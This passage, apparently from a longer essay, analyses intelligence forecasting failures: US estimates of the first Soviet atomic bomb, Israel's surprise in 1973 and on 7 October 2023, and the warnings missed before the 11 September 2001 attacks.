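Some forecasters had less excuse than others for overlooking Soviet espionage. Gordin says that Groves knew more than anyone about it but seems not to have considered it in his forecasts. ORE still thought in July 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying, although British authorities had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for atomic espionage that February.

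The estimates also left out Stalin's power to direct resources to the bomb. Gordin argues that Groves was right about many of the obstacles, and that ore and heavy industry slowed the Soviet programme more than physics did. But Groves judged what a ruined economy could achieve under normal conditions. Stalin could strip factories from eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and deprive civilians of resources without fearing public protest. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* attributed the result to the "top priority" the project had received.

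An estimate based on obstacles will tend to give too late a date if the analysts can't see the ways around them. The Soviet Union got around its obstacles by mining poorer ore, taking more from occupied territory and choosing graphite over heavy water. Export controls may have prompted another workaround. In 1947 the Americans stopped shipments of vacuum pumps that the Bitterfeld plant needed. Lowenhaupt doubts that this slowed the bomb much, but says it forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of equipment itself.

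### Would a single chief of nuclear intelligence have done better?

Steury puts much of the blame on ORE's priorities. None of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, because the blockade of Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. He also suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, preferred hard data to the reports of secret agents. This is hard to reconcile with Lowenhaupt's account, in which his colleagues got plenty of hard data from agents. They had Bitterfeld's calcium analysed in a laboratory, collected box-by-box shipping figures and asked Union Carbide to check the process.

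In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton blames the late estimates on the division of responsibility among agencies. During the war, Groves ran a single intelligence operation against the German bomb programme, and it established that Germany was far from a bomb. Houghton says the Americans dismantled this system after 1945 and, as a result, misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues reject this explanation. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after invading armies gave them access to its scientists and laboratories, and they could not get such access in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner says that a central authority would have helped only if better estimates had existed elsewhere in the government, and Houghton's own evidence suggests that there were none. In Rovner's view, a powerful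 chief might even have made the mistake harder to correct.

Both objections are convincing, and other evidence supports them. Lowenhaupt's section moved from the Manhattan Project to the new central agency as a unit, so at least some of the wartime expertise survived. By 1949 the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA were producing a joint estimate, and it was wrong. Groves was the obvious candidate to run a centralised system, but his own forecasts were among the worst.

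Nancy Gallagher goes further and argues that Groves and his allies manufactured a consensus about Soviet backwardness, shutting out scientists who disagreed, because they wanted to keep the American monopoly rather than negotiate international control of the bomb. Groves did have a motive, and Rovner agrees that excluding outside scientists did more harm than decentralisation. But Gallagher's chief example of a scientist who knew how fast Soviet scientists could work is Oppenheimer, and his own 1948 forecast was badly wrong. British intelligence also based its forecast on uranium being scarce, and predicted the bomb more than a year too late. The two governments shared information about ore, so the British error is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that people without Groves's motive could make the same mistake.

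### The detection of the test

The United States learned of the test from a surveillance system it had begun building two years earlier. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lowenhaupt says in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that early intelligence about German scientists working for the Soviet Union encouraged the air force to start watching long before anyone expected a test. An interim network was operating regularly by the spring of 1949.

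According to Burr, a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September carrying filters to catch radioactive dust, and a Geiger counter at the base in Alaska detected radioactivity on them. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had come from natural events such as earthquakes. More aircraft then collected samples. Britain sent up some of them after the Americans told it that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. Private and government laboratories analysed the debris, and the Navy found traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

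The system's 111 false alarms were tolerable because an alert led only to more tests and flights. Its operators could use a much lower alarm threshold than an analyst whose warning might set off a military mobilisation.

On 9 September the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. The report's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Yet an ORE paper of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. Burr takes the paper as a sign of how little contact ORE had with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also explain the mistake, because very few people were allowed to know about the detection system.

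Hillenkoetter defended his agency before a congressional committee on 17 October. He said the estimate had been wrong by "a few months" and he did not think "we were taken by surprise". The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic, saying that nobody could get intelligence from Russia on demand.

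Hillenkoetter had defended the estimate by measuring its error from the "earliest possible" date. This was a poor defence, since the CIA had told Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". The Soviet test in August 1949 came before any date in the CIA's range.

### Honest error or complacency?

There is a good case that the error was honest, because the analysts had very little to work with. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and Bukharin's *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes nuclear cities hidden in dense forests and left off the maps. ORE warned in its first estimate that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". The estimates were too late even though the estimators had tried to be cautious. According to the State Department's note of 1949, military planners wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union would solve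 its problems fairly quickly.

It is still fair to call the American analysts complacent about the ore shortage. By the end of 1947 they had shipping papers for calcium sent to a uranium plant near Moscow and a laboratory analysis showing that the calcium was pure enough for reactors. Yet that December the CIA judged it "almost certain" that the Soviet Union could not produce a bomb before 1951. In July 1948 it moved the earliest date up to mid-1950. It had also just accepted that Soviet ore reserves were larger, but this did not change its most probable date.

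Analysts could not have worked out the date of the test from the calcium. A large order showed only that the Soviet Union meant to build big reactors, not that it had built them. A reasonable analyst might still have said in 1948 that a bomb could come at any time from 1949 to 1953, with little confidence in any single year.

Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, gave a similar explanation a month after the test. He complained to Hillenkoetter in writing of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant that estimates of Soviet uranium relied entirely on prewar geology.

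A general reluctance to think badly of Moscow is a less likely cause, because American estimators exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. ORE did judge, correctly in Steury's view, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and this may have made the bomb seem less urgent.

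## Why did Israel's intelligence discount the signs of war in 1973, and again in 2023?

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights, land Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most of Israel's reservists were at home. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the 19-day war. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border barrier into southern Israel. The attackers killed at least 1,195 people and abducted 251.

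In both 1973 and 2023, the leaders of Israeli military intelligence believed that the enemy would not attack. They had better information than the Americans who misdated the first Soviet bomb, who knew little about the Soviet programme. Israeli military intelligence knew a great deal about the armies it was watching in 1973, and by 2023 it had a copy of Hamas's plan.

Such a mistake is especially dangerous for Israel. In *Strategic Surprise* (Institute for National Security Studies, Tel Aviv, 2025), the intelligence scholar Avner Barnea writes that David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, chose to have a small regular army and a large reserve to save money for developing the country. Israel would call up the reserve when intelligence warned of war. Without a warning, the small army would have to fight alone.

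### The Concept

After the 1973 war the government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its partial report, extracted in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), blamed the surprise largely on a belief that Israelis came to call "the Concept". It amounts to a short argument:

1. Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its main airfields.
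2. Egypt did not yet have that air power.
3. Syria would start an all-out war only together with Egypt.
4. So neither country would attack soon.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise rested on reliable information about Egyptian thinking, and for several years events seemed to confirm it. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt stopped waiting for the means to reconquer large parts of Sinai. He decided instead on a limited attack, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, that would start a political process to recover the rest. He could do this without bombing Israeli airfields.

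Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy. General Eli Zeira, who became head of military intelligence in October 1972, denied this. Whoever was right, military intelligence did not revise the premise.

Zeira knew that his argument depended on Egypt behaving as he expected. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records him telling a meeting that Egypt's steps looked like preparations for war. He called an Egyptian attack "an illogical act" and very unlikely, but added that in the Middle East "logic doesn't always work".

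He also assured the army that if the enemy decided on all-out war, he would give enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves. This made the Concept more dangerous. The commission found that the army relied completely on his assurance and had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts by themselves.

### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser and the Mossad's best-placed spy. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, began preparing for war under an alert called Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, and no attack came.

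There were good reasons for the alert. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft, which could strike inside Israel, had arrived in Egypt that April. Their arrival weakened the second premise of the Concept, so even someone who accepted Zeira's reasoning could no longer dismiss the possibility of war.

Records of Israeli leaders' discussions suggest that the alert was more modest than popular accounts describe. Reservists were called up for an Independence Day parade rather than out of fear of war, and most of the other preparations would have taken effect only in the medium or long term. Popular accounts usually put the cost of the mobilisation at tens of millions of Israeli pounds and say it left the leaders reluctant to mobilise again, but the expense may explain less of their hesitation in October than those accounts suggest.

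The quiet of May strengthened Zeira's position, because he had contradicted the defence minister and the chief of staff and had apparently been proved right. But it was weak evidence for his reasoning. Negotiations seemed to have averted an Egyptian attack that month, according to an essay by the CIA historian Matthew Penney in the agency's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). If Egypt had only postponed its attack, Zeira had correctly predicted that there would be no war in May but had misjudged why.

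### From the exercise to the last morning

In September Syria massed troops and anti-aircraft missiles near the Golan Heights. On 24 September General Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded Israel's northern front, told the General Staff that he might get too little warning of an attack. Dayan visited the Golan two days later, warned Syria publicly and agreed to send some more tanks and guns.

On the evening of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv. He warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that an attack was coming, although accounts differ on how clearly he said that Egypt would take part. Egypt's role mattered because the Concept's third premise was that Syria would not attack without Egypt. An analyst who was sure that Egypt would stay out could therefore discount almost any report about Syria.

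Egypt began a large exercise near the canal on 1 October. Israeli military intelligence took the Egyptian buildup to be part of the exercise and the Syrian one to be defensive. Egypt had held similar exercises before, but the commission pointed out that the forces at the front were now larger than ever and arranged differently. On 3 October General Aryeh Shalev, the head of military intelligence's research department, told Meir and her advisers that a joint attack was unlikely because Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces in Sinai. Nobody at the meeting disagreed. Meir put the matter on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of 7 October, but the war began on 6 October.

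On the night of 4–5 October, Israel intercepted messages showing that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. An Egyptian exercise could not account for the evacuation. Zeira later testified that the news had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he did not change his forecast.

On the eve of the war, military intelligence set out a long list of warning signs in a paper, and acknowledged in the fortieth paragraph that the Egyptian deployment looked like preparation for an attack. It then repeated that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed, and concluded that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low". This version of the argument was harder to test than the original, because Israel could count the aircraft in Egypt but could only infer what Sadat thought of his chances. Almost any troop movement was compatible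 with the claim that he still thought them poor.

Five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in the research department believed by then that war was certain or very likely. The political and military leaders they served did not know this, because they received only the agreed estimate. Intelligence officers in the navy and in the northern command had also concluded that the enemy was preparing for war. They had seen fewer secret reports than the research department and relied more on what the enemy's forces were doing, which may have helped them.

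Marwan met Zamir in London that night and warned him that war was about to begin. At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October Zeira reported that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m. Meir approved a full mobilisation at 9.25. She and her ministers decided against striking first, for political reasons. The attack began at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than expected.

The warning had not failed completely. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) stresses that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. The historian Azar Gat, replying to Barnea in the INSS article, says that intelligence about the Syrian build-up led Israel to increase its tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177. He argues that without those tanks and the mobilisation that followed Marwan's message, Syria would have taken the heights.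 Military intelligence had thus given useful warning of Syria's ability to attack, even as it assured everyone that no attack would come.

### The devices that were switched off

Zeira thought he had a safeguard in case his analysts were wrong. Israel had hidden battery-operated listening devices in Egypt, called the "special means of collection". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they could pick up telephone and cable traffic, as well as conversations in rooms with telephones. Meir and Dayan were certain that the devices would alert them to an attack. But one had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months earlier, and officials feared exposing the others, so they limited the devices' use and allowed only Zeira to authorise switching them on.

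Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of intelligence, argues in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) that Israel mobilised so late, despite having so much information, because its leaders had been misinformed about whether the devices were working. They took the lack of any alarm from the devices as a reason to believe Zeira, although the devices had run for only a few hours in the days before the war. The lack of an alarm was some evidence against an attack only while the devices were switched on.

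Bar-Joseph also holds that Zeira knowingly misled his superiors, and he attributes much of the failure to Zeira's authoritarian manner and need for definite answers. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan’s Voice*, re-examines whether the deception was deliberate and how likely the devices were to have given a warning had they been turned on. Both questions affect how much blame Zeira deserves. It is easier to show that Meir and Dayan misunderstood the situation than what Zeira intended. Even if turned on, the devices might have missed the plan, which Egypt kept secret from most of its own officers.

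Zeira's testimony does not help his case, however. He told the commission that these devices were his "insurance" in case the analysts were wrong. By most accounts, he had refused to use them earlier because he thought an attack was not imminent and did not want to put them at risk. In doing so, he relied on the same judgement the devices were meant to check.

### The Agranat Commission and the case for ambiguity

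The Agranat Commission held Zeira mainly responsible for the mistaken estimate. It recommended dismissing Elazar, who it thought should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of the week before the war. It cleared Dayan, reasoning that a reasonable minister did not have to order more precautions than his generals recommended. It praised Meir for deciding quickly on the last morning.

These findings are hard to reconcile, because Elazar and Dayan had received the same reassurance from the same agency, but the commission accepted it as an excuse only for Dayan. Elazar, as the soldier, could be expected to judge the danger from enemy deployments for himself, but Dayan, a former chief of staff, was no less able to do so.

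The commission's criticism of the system is more convincing. Only military intelligence produced national estimates, and the prime minister had no intelligence adviser of her own who might have questioned them. The commission recommended strengthening analysis in the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the army's regional commands, so that one department could no longer decide what the government believed.

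Zeira and Shalev later argued in their defence that they had accurately reported the enemy's capabilities and readiness, and that this should have been enough for the army to mobilise. This is partly true, as the reinforcement of the Golan shows. But they had also judged Egypt's intentions and told their clients that war was unlikely, so they could not fault those clients for believing them.

Others have argued that the evidence was ambiguous. In his essay for the CIA, Penney points out that Sadat had threatened war repeatedly over the previous two years without starting one. He says it was reasonable to read the threats as a bargaining tactic and the troop movements as another exercise. More broadly, Gat counts about a dozen attempts in the twentieth century to open a war with a surprise attack, and says that every one succeeded, whatever the structure of the victim's intelligence services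 or the personalities of their chiefs.

Gat's count helps correct accounts that blame everything on Zeira, but it would leave out any attack that was cancelled because of a successful warning. The ambiguous evidence in late September would have justified an estimate of, for example, one chance in four, but it was a poor reason for calling the probability very low. By 5 October Zeira had a sign he could not explain, and most of his own specialists disagreed with him, so it was complacent to keep the same estimate.

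### Why American analysts made the same mistake

American agencies also predicted peace, and their post-mortem in December 1973 called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. A CIA report in mid-September described the Syrian movements as preparations for war disguised as training. Another, on 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, with all units in position by the end of the month. On 4 October the agencies still judged major hostilities unlikely.

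Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Americans had not taken seriously the idea of starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect. According to the CIA's summary of its declassified records, its analysts also did not explore whether leaders might go to war for political ends, even at the risk of losing.

This is too sweeping, because some American analysts had said that. A national estimate of May 1973 stated that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences and not in the hope of military gains. In the same month a State Department memorandum, described in the National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009), argued that Sadat would fight to draw the great powers into negotiations. It called renewed hostilities "a better than even bet" if the coming United Nations debate brought no progress.

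Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, therefore reverses Kissinger's explanation. She argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well but didn't take them seriously enough because they underrated his army. This fits the May estimates better than Kissinger's account does, and the analysts' view of the Egyptian army resembles Admiral Kimmel's low opinion of the Japanese. Her explanation works less well for 6 October, when the CIA wrote that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria. These were judgments about what each country would choose to do, although they rested on a low opinion of its army.

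American and British officials also discounted the signs of war, partly because they trusted Israel's judgment. The Americans assumed that the Israelis would notice an attack on their own country and ask for help. Rezk quotes Ray Cline, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau: "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves". In London, a general in the defence intelligence staff dismissed a colonel's prediction of an Egyptian attack because the Israelis said their defences on the canal were impregnable.

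Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025) that American intelligence accepted Israel's view that the troop movements were an exercise and then repeated it to the Israelis, which made them more confident.

Here too, some people saw the danger. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* reports that an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, concluded in September that war was imminent. She briefed the CIA on 4 October, but its analysts were sceptical. They also lacked information that the White House had. According to Rezk, Kissinger had kept to himself private messages from Sadat and Soviet warnings that the Arabs were serious.

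### The attack of 7 October 2023

Before 2023, Israeli leaders and intelligence officers generally believed that Hamas was deterred, because it had to govern Gaza and had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The most recent was in May 2023. Successive governments let Qatar send money to Gaza, partly to keep the territory calm. Officials worried more about Hezbollah in Lebanon, which was better armed. As in 1973, they also expected to learn from intelligence in time if the enemy changed its mind.

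The army had recognised Hamas's strength. A 2019 operational concept described both Hamas and Hezbollah as organised, well-trained and well-equipped "terror armies". More than a year before the attack, the army also obtained a Hamas plan for invading Israel, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". The plan largely matched what happened on 7 October. Several senior officers reportedly saw it, including the head of military intelligence, but it did not reach the prime minister, the defence minister or the army's top leadership.

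In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence, warned that a recent Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. Her superiors called the scenario "totally imaginative". She persisted, and the army's Gaza Division then wrote a paper warning of a large invasion in which Hamas meant to take up to 250 hostages. A few days before the attack she again urged officers to prepare. Women soldiers who watched the border had also reported that Hamas was practising kidnappings and attacks on military posts. They had seen people digging holes and planting explosives near the fence. Some Israelis believe that sexism made officers more willing to dismiss these reports.

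A warning that Israel received earlier in 2023, of an attack that did not come, may also have contributed. Some reports say that Hamas had planned to attack on the eve of Passover but called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli deployment. If so, the warning that the army recorded as a false alarm was right and may have prevented the attack.

Hamas also made its preparations harder to see. It reportedly planned the attack over wired telephones. It may also have signalled that it wanted to avoid a war, using channels it expected Israel to monitor. Israel had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack, but if Hamas planned the attack over wired telephones, it is not clear how much those radios would have revealed.

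Late on 6 October the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, learned that many Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. The same thing had happened before without an attack. Barnea argues that the officers who discussed the signs in the early hours considered only how likely an attack was, and thought it unlikely. He says that if they had also weighed the harm an attack would do, they would have raised the alert and sent more troops at dawn. His argument is strong because a few hours of alert on one short border would have been a far smaller burden than calling up the reserves, as Israel would have had to do in 1973.

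The army and the Shin Bet published the results of their own inquiries in February and March 2025, and both acknowledged that they had failed. The army found that for years it had misjudged Hamas's intentions and had not considered a mass ground invasion realistic. The Shin Bet said it had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated the plan as a threat to prepare for. It also blamed government policy, including the Qatari payments, for allowing Hamas to build up its forces. Qatar says that it coordinated the payments fully with Israel and that the money went to needy families and public servants.

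The Shin Bet's criticism of the government deserves more caution than its admissions about itself, but the two are connected, because a government that pays for calm has reason to welcome reports that the policy is working. This does not prove that analysts shaped their reports to please the government. They had enough evidence of Hamas's restraint to reach the same view without pressure.

### What the reforms changed

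Barnea's claim that Israel carried out none of the major reforms recommended after 1973 is too broad. He is right about the adviser to the prime minister. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the post but resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and cooperation, and nobody replaced him. But Bar describes Israeli agencies competing after 1973 to challenge one another's assumptions, partly to win politicians' attention. Military intelligence also set up a department, known as the "Devil's Advocate", to argue against its prevailing estimates.

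According to Israeli television, the head of that department warned four times in the three weeks before the 2023 attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He says that two of his papers went to all the military and political decision-makers. If his account is correct, Israel's leaders in 2023 had the dissent in writing and still did not act on it, whereas Meir did not know in 1973 that most of the specialists disagreed with the official estimate.

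Some leniency is warranted because his papers gave only strategic warning, and clients may discount a department whose job is always to disagree. The reform gave dissenters a way to be heard, but it gave ministers no way to know when the dissenters were right.

The memory of 1973 also pushed Israeli analysts towards overestimating threats at times, as when they suspected that Sadat's peace visit of 1977 might be a trick. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, said the trauma had made analysts hesitant and inclined to study capabilities, for fear of misjudging intentions again. By 2023 they knew in detail about one capability, Hamas's invasion plan, but discounted it because of a judgement about Hamas's intentions.

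Barnea and Gat draw different lessons from this. Barnea wants outside experts to help overhaul Israeli intelligence and cites British and American reforms as models, although those countries have also had serious failures. Gat expects surprises to continue. He does not think Israel can stay on high alert permanently, but he wants it to keep enough forces in place to prevent a catastrophe when no warning comes. The extra hundred tanks on the Golan did this in 1973, though the agency that had reported the Syrian build-up did not believe Syria would attack.

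## What failed before 11 September 2001, if warnings had been given?

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. American intelligence had warned its government throughout the summer of 2001 that a major attack was coming, whereas Israeli military intelligence had told its government in October 1973 that war was unlikely.

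### The warnings of 2001

Strategic warning began years before the attacks. In a July 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, calls the estimate an excellent summary of what was then known. The 1997 update was poorer. The agencies had learned by then that bin Laden ran his own terrorist group, but they gave him three sentences in six pages and did not mention al-Qaeda. They completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

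There were many shorter warnings. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the CIA put more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden in the President's Daily Brief, the secret digest it prepared for the president. The table lists that year's main warnings, taken from the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. Richard Clarke was the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, and Condoleezza Rice was the national security adviser.

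| Date | Warning | Recipients | Time, place and method | Action at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | FBI summary of threat reports | FBI field offices | No details, and no suggestion of a threat at home | Headquarters asked offices to search their sources and databases |
| 16–17 May | Anonymous call to a US embassy about an attack by bin Laden's supporters | Clarke's interagency group | In the United States, with "high explosives"; no date | The group discussed it, but nobody could corroborate it |
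| 22 June | CIA message about a possible suicide attack | CIA station chiefs | A US target, within days | Troops in six countries went on the highest alert, and the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain |
| 28 June | Clarke's note that a major attack was likely | Rice | July; no place or method | The CIA pressed foreign governments to break up al-Qaeda cells |
| 2 July | FBI message | Federal agencies, state and local police | Probably abroad, though possibly at home | The FBI asked for "extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific measures |
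| 5 July | CIA briefings | Domestic agencies; separately, the attorney general | Imminent, mainly or wholly overseas | Agency staff understood that they could not send advisories to the field |
| 31 July | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular | Airlines and airports | Near term, particularly Arabia or Israel; some groups trained for hijackings | No new checks at airports or on aircraft |
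| 6 August | President's Daily Brief | President George W. Bush | In the United States, possibly by hijacking; no date or target | No White House meeting about it |

These warnings were right about the attacker and the scale of the attack, but Clarke and analysts at four agencies expected an attack in July. When July passed quietly, the warnings could have looked like false alarms, although new reports suggested that bin Laden had only postponed his plans, perhaps by two months. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had already asked whether bin Laden was feeding the Americans threats to study their reactions. The Commission could not establish that the summer's reports concerned the September plot. If they were about other plots, the analysts were right about al-Qaeda's general intention but had less advance notice of this attack than the table suggests.

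The brief of 6 August was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The White House declassified it in April 2004, and the text appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Bin Laden Vows to ‘Bring the Fighting to America’* (2004). Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and two of the analysts who prepared the answer wanted to tell him that the danger at home was current and serious. Most of the evidence that carried a date was from 1997 to 1999, including an uncorroborated report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to free a jailed cleric. The brief ended with newer material: suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", the telephone call in May, and about 70 FBI investigations that the bureau linked to bin Laden.

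Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the article was "historical in nature", which is true of most of it but not of the last two paragraphs. He also found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody checked what the investigations involved. Bush said he would have acted if his advisers had told him of a cell in the country. Clarke had told Rice at least twice that al-Qaeda probably had cells there, though he was reasoning from past cases and had no new reports.

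### The leads that nobody joined

While senior officials read these general warnings, junior officers held information about two of the future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa, but then lost him in Bangkok. In March it received a report that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.

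The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. For more than 18 months, nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist. An FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message to tell the bureau about their travel, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing.

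Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000. On 11 June 2001, CIA and FBI analysts showed his photograph to FBI agents in New York, but the CIA analyst did not mention the visa. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July. On 21 August an FBI analyst at the CIA found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its importance, and both men were on the watchlist by 24 August. The FBI then gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Headquarters had marked it "Routine", which allowed him 30 days. A more experienced agent asked to help and, when an analyst refused, wrote back that "someday someone will die". The analyst had cited the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases, which did not in fact forbid it.

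In July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended listing the schools and checking the visas of applicants. The managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the attacks. He worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. The Commission doubts that acting on his advice would have uncovered the plot, but doing so might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

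In August 2001, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman, for overstaying his visa. He knew little about flying but had been training on a Boeing 747 simulator. The local FBI agents suspected he planned a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters thought the agents lacked evidence of a link to a foreign power, which a warrant would have required. When a headquarters agent complained that the request was meant to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters agent answered that this was not going to happen.

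George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, heard about Moussaoui on 23 August, in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no connection to al-Qaeda and left the case to the FBI, whose acting director learned of the arrest only on 11 September. Two days after the attacks, British intelligence discovered that Moussaoui had been to an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist already in American custody, also recognised him from the camps. The Commission thinks either fact would have broken the deadlock over the warrant.

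Someone who had seen all this in late August could have warned that al-Qaeda members were in the United States and might be planning to hijack airliners. Even without a date or a target, this tactical warning would have been precise enough to justify a manhunt and tighter airport checks. It might still not have prevented the attacks. The Commission says that arresting Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plan, but that investigators would have needed luck to find them in time. Neither man was one of the hijacker pilots. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

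### The Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission attributed the disaster to failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

Calling this a failure of "imagination" is slightly misleading, because several officials had imagined something similar. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office included a suicide hijacking among its scenarios, but called it "an option of last resort" because the hijackers would be unable to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

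The Commission complained that nobody followed such ideas through. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, analysts had worked out a routine for avoiding surprise: imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would come first, look for those signs, and prepare defences. According to the Commission, these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". If analysts had applied them to hijacked aircraft, they would have seen that al-Qaeda needed people who could fly large jets. They would then have listed flight training as a sign, and the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis would have meant more to those who read them.

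The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush took major action against al-Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan. Both told the Commission they understood bin Laden was dangerous. But al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and officials in both administrations regarded an invasion as practically inconceivable. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking Rice whether the government thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal".

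The Commission described a failure of capabilities, by which it meant that the government was relying on institutions built for the Cold War. Air defence was directed at aircraft coming from abroad. The FBI had no means of linking what its field agents knew to national priorities, and the FAA was poor at acting before a threat became specific.

The management failure is clearest in what happened after Tenet signed a memorandum in December 1998. "We are at war," he wrote, and he wanted no resources or people spared. The head of the National Security Agency believed the order applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for other agencies. The inspector general found that no comprehensive plan followed, and that CIA managers moved money out of counterterrorism programmes while asking for more. Tenet called the criticism about the plan "flat wrong", according to NPR (2007).

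### How much of this is hindsight?

The Commission quotes Wohlstetter's remark that signals look clear only after the event. Clarke testified that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. Investigators nearly always find that some relevant information was available before a surprise attack. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure", a phrase cited in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*. Finding such information therefore does not show that an agency was unusually careless.

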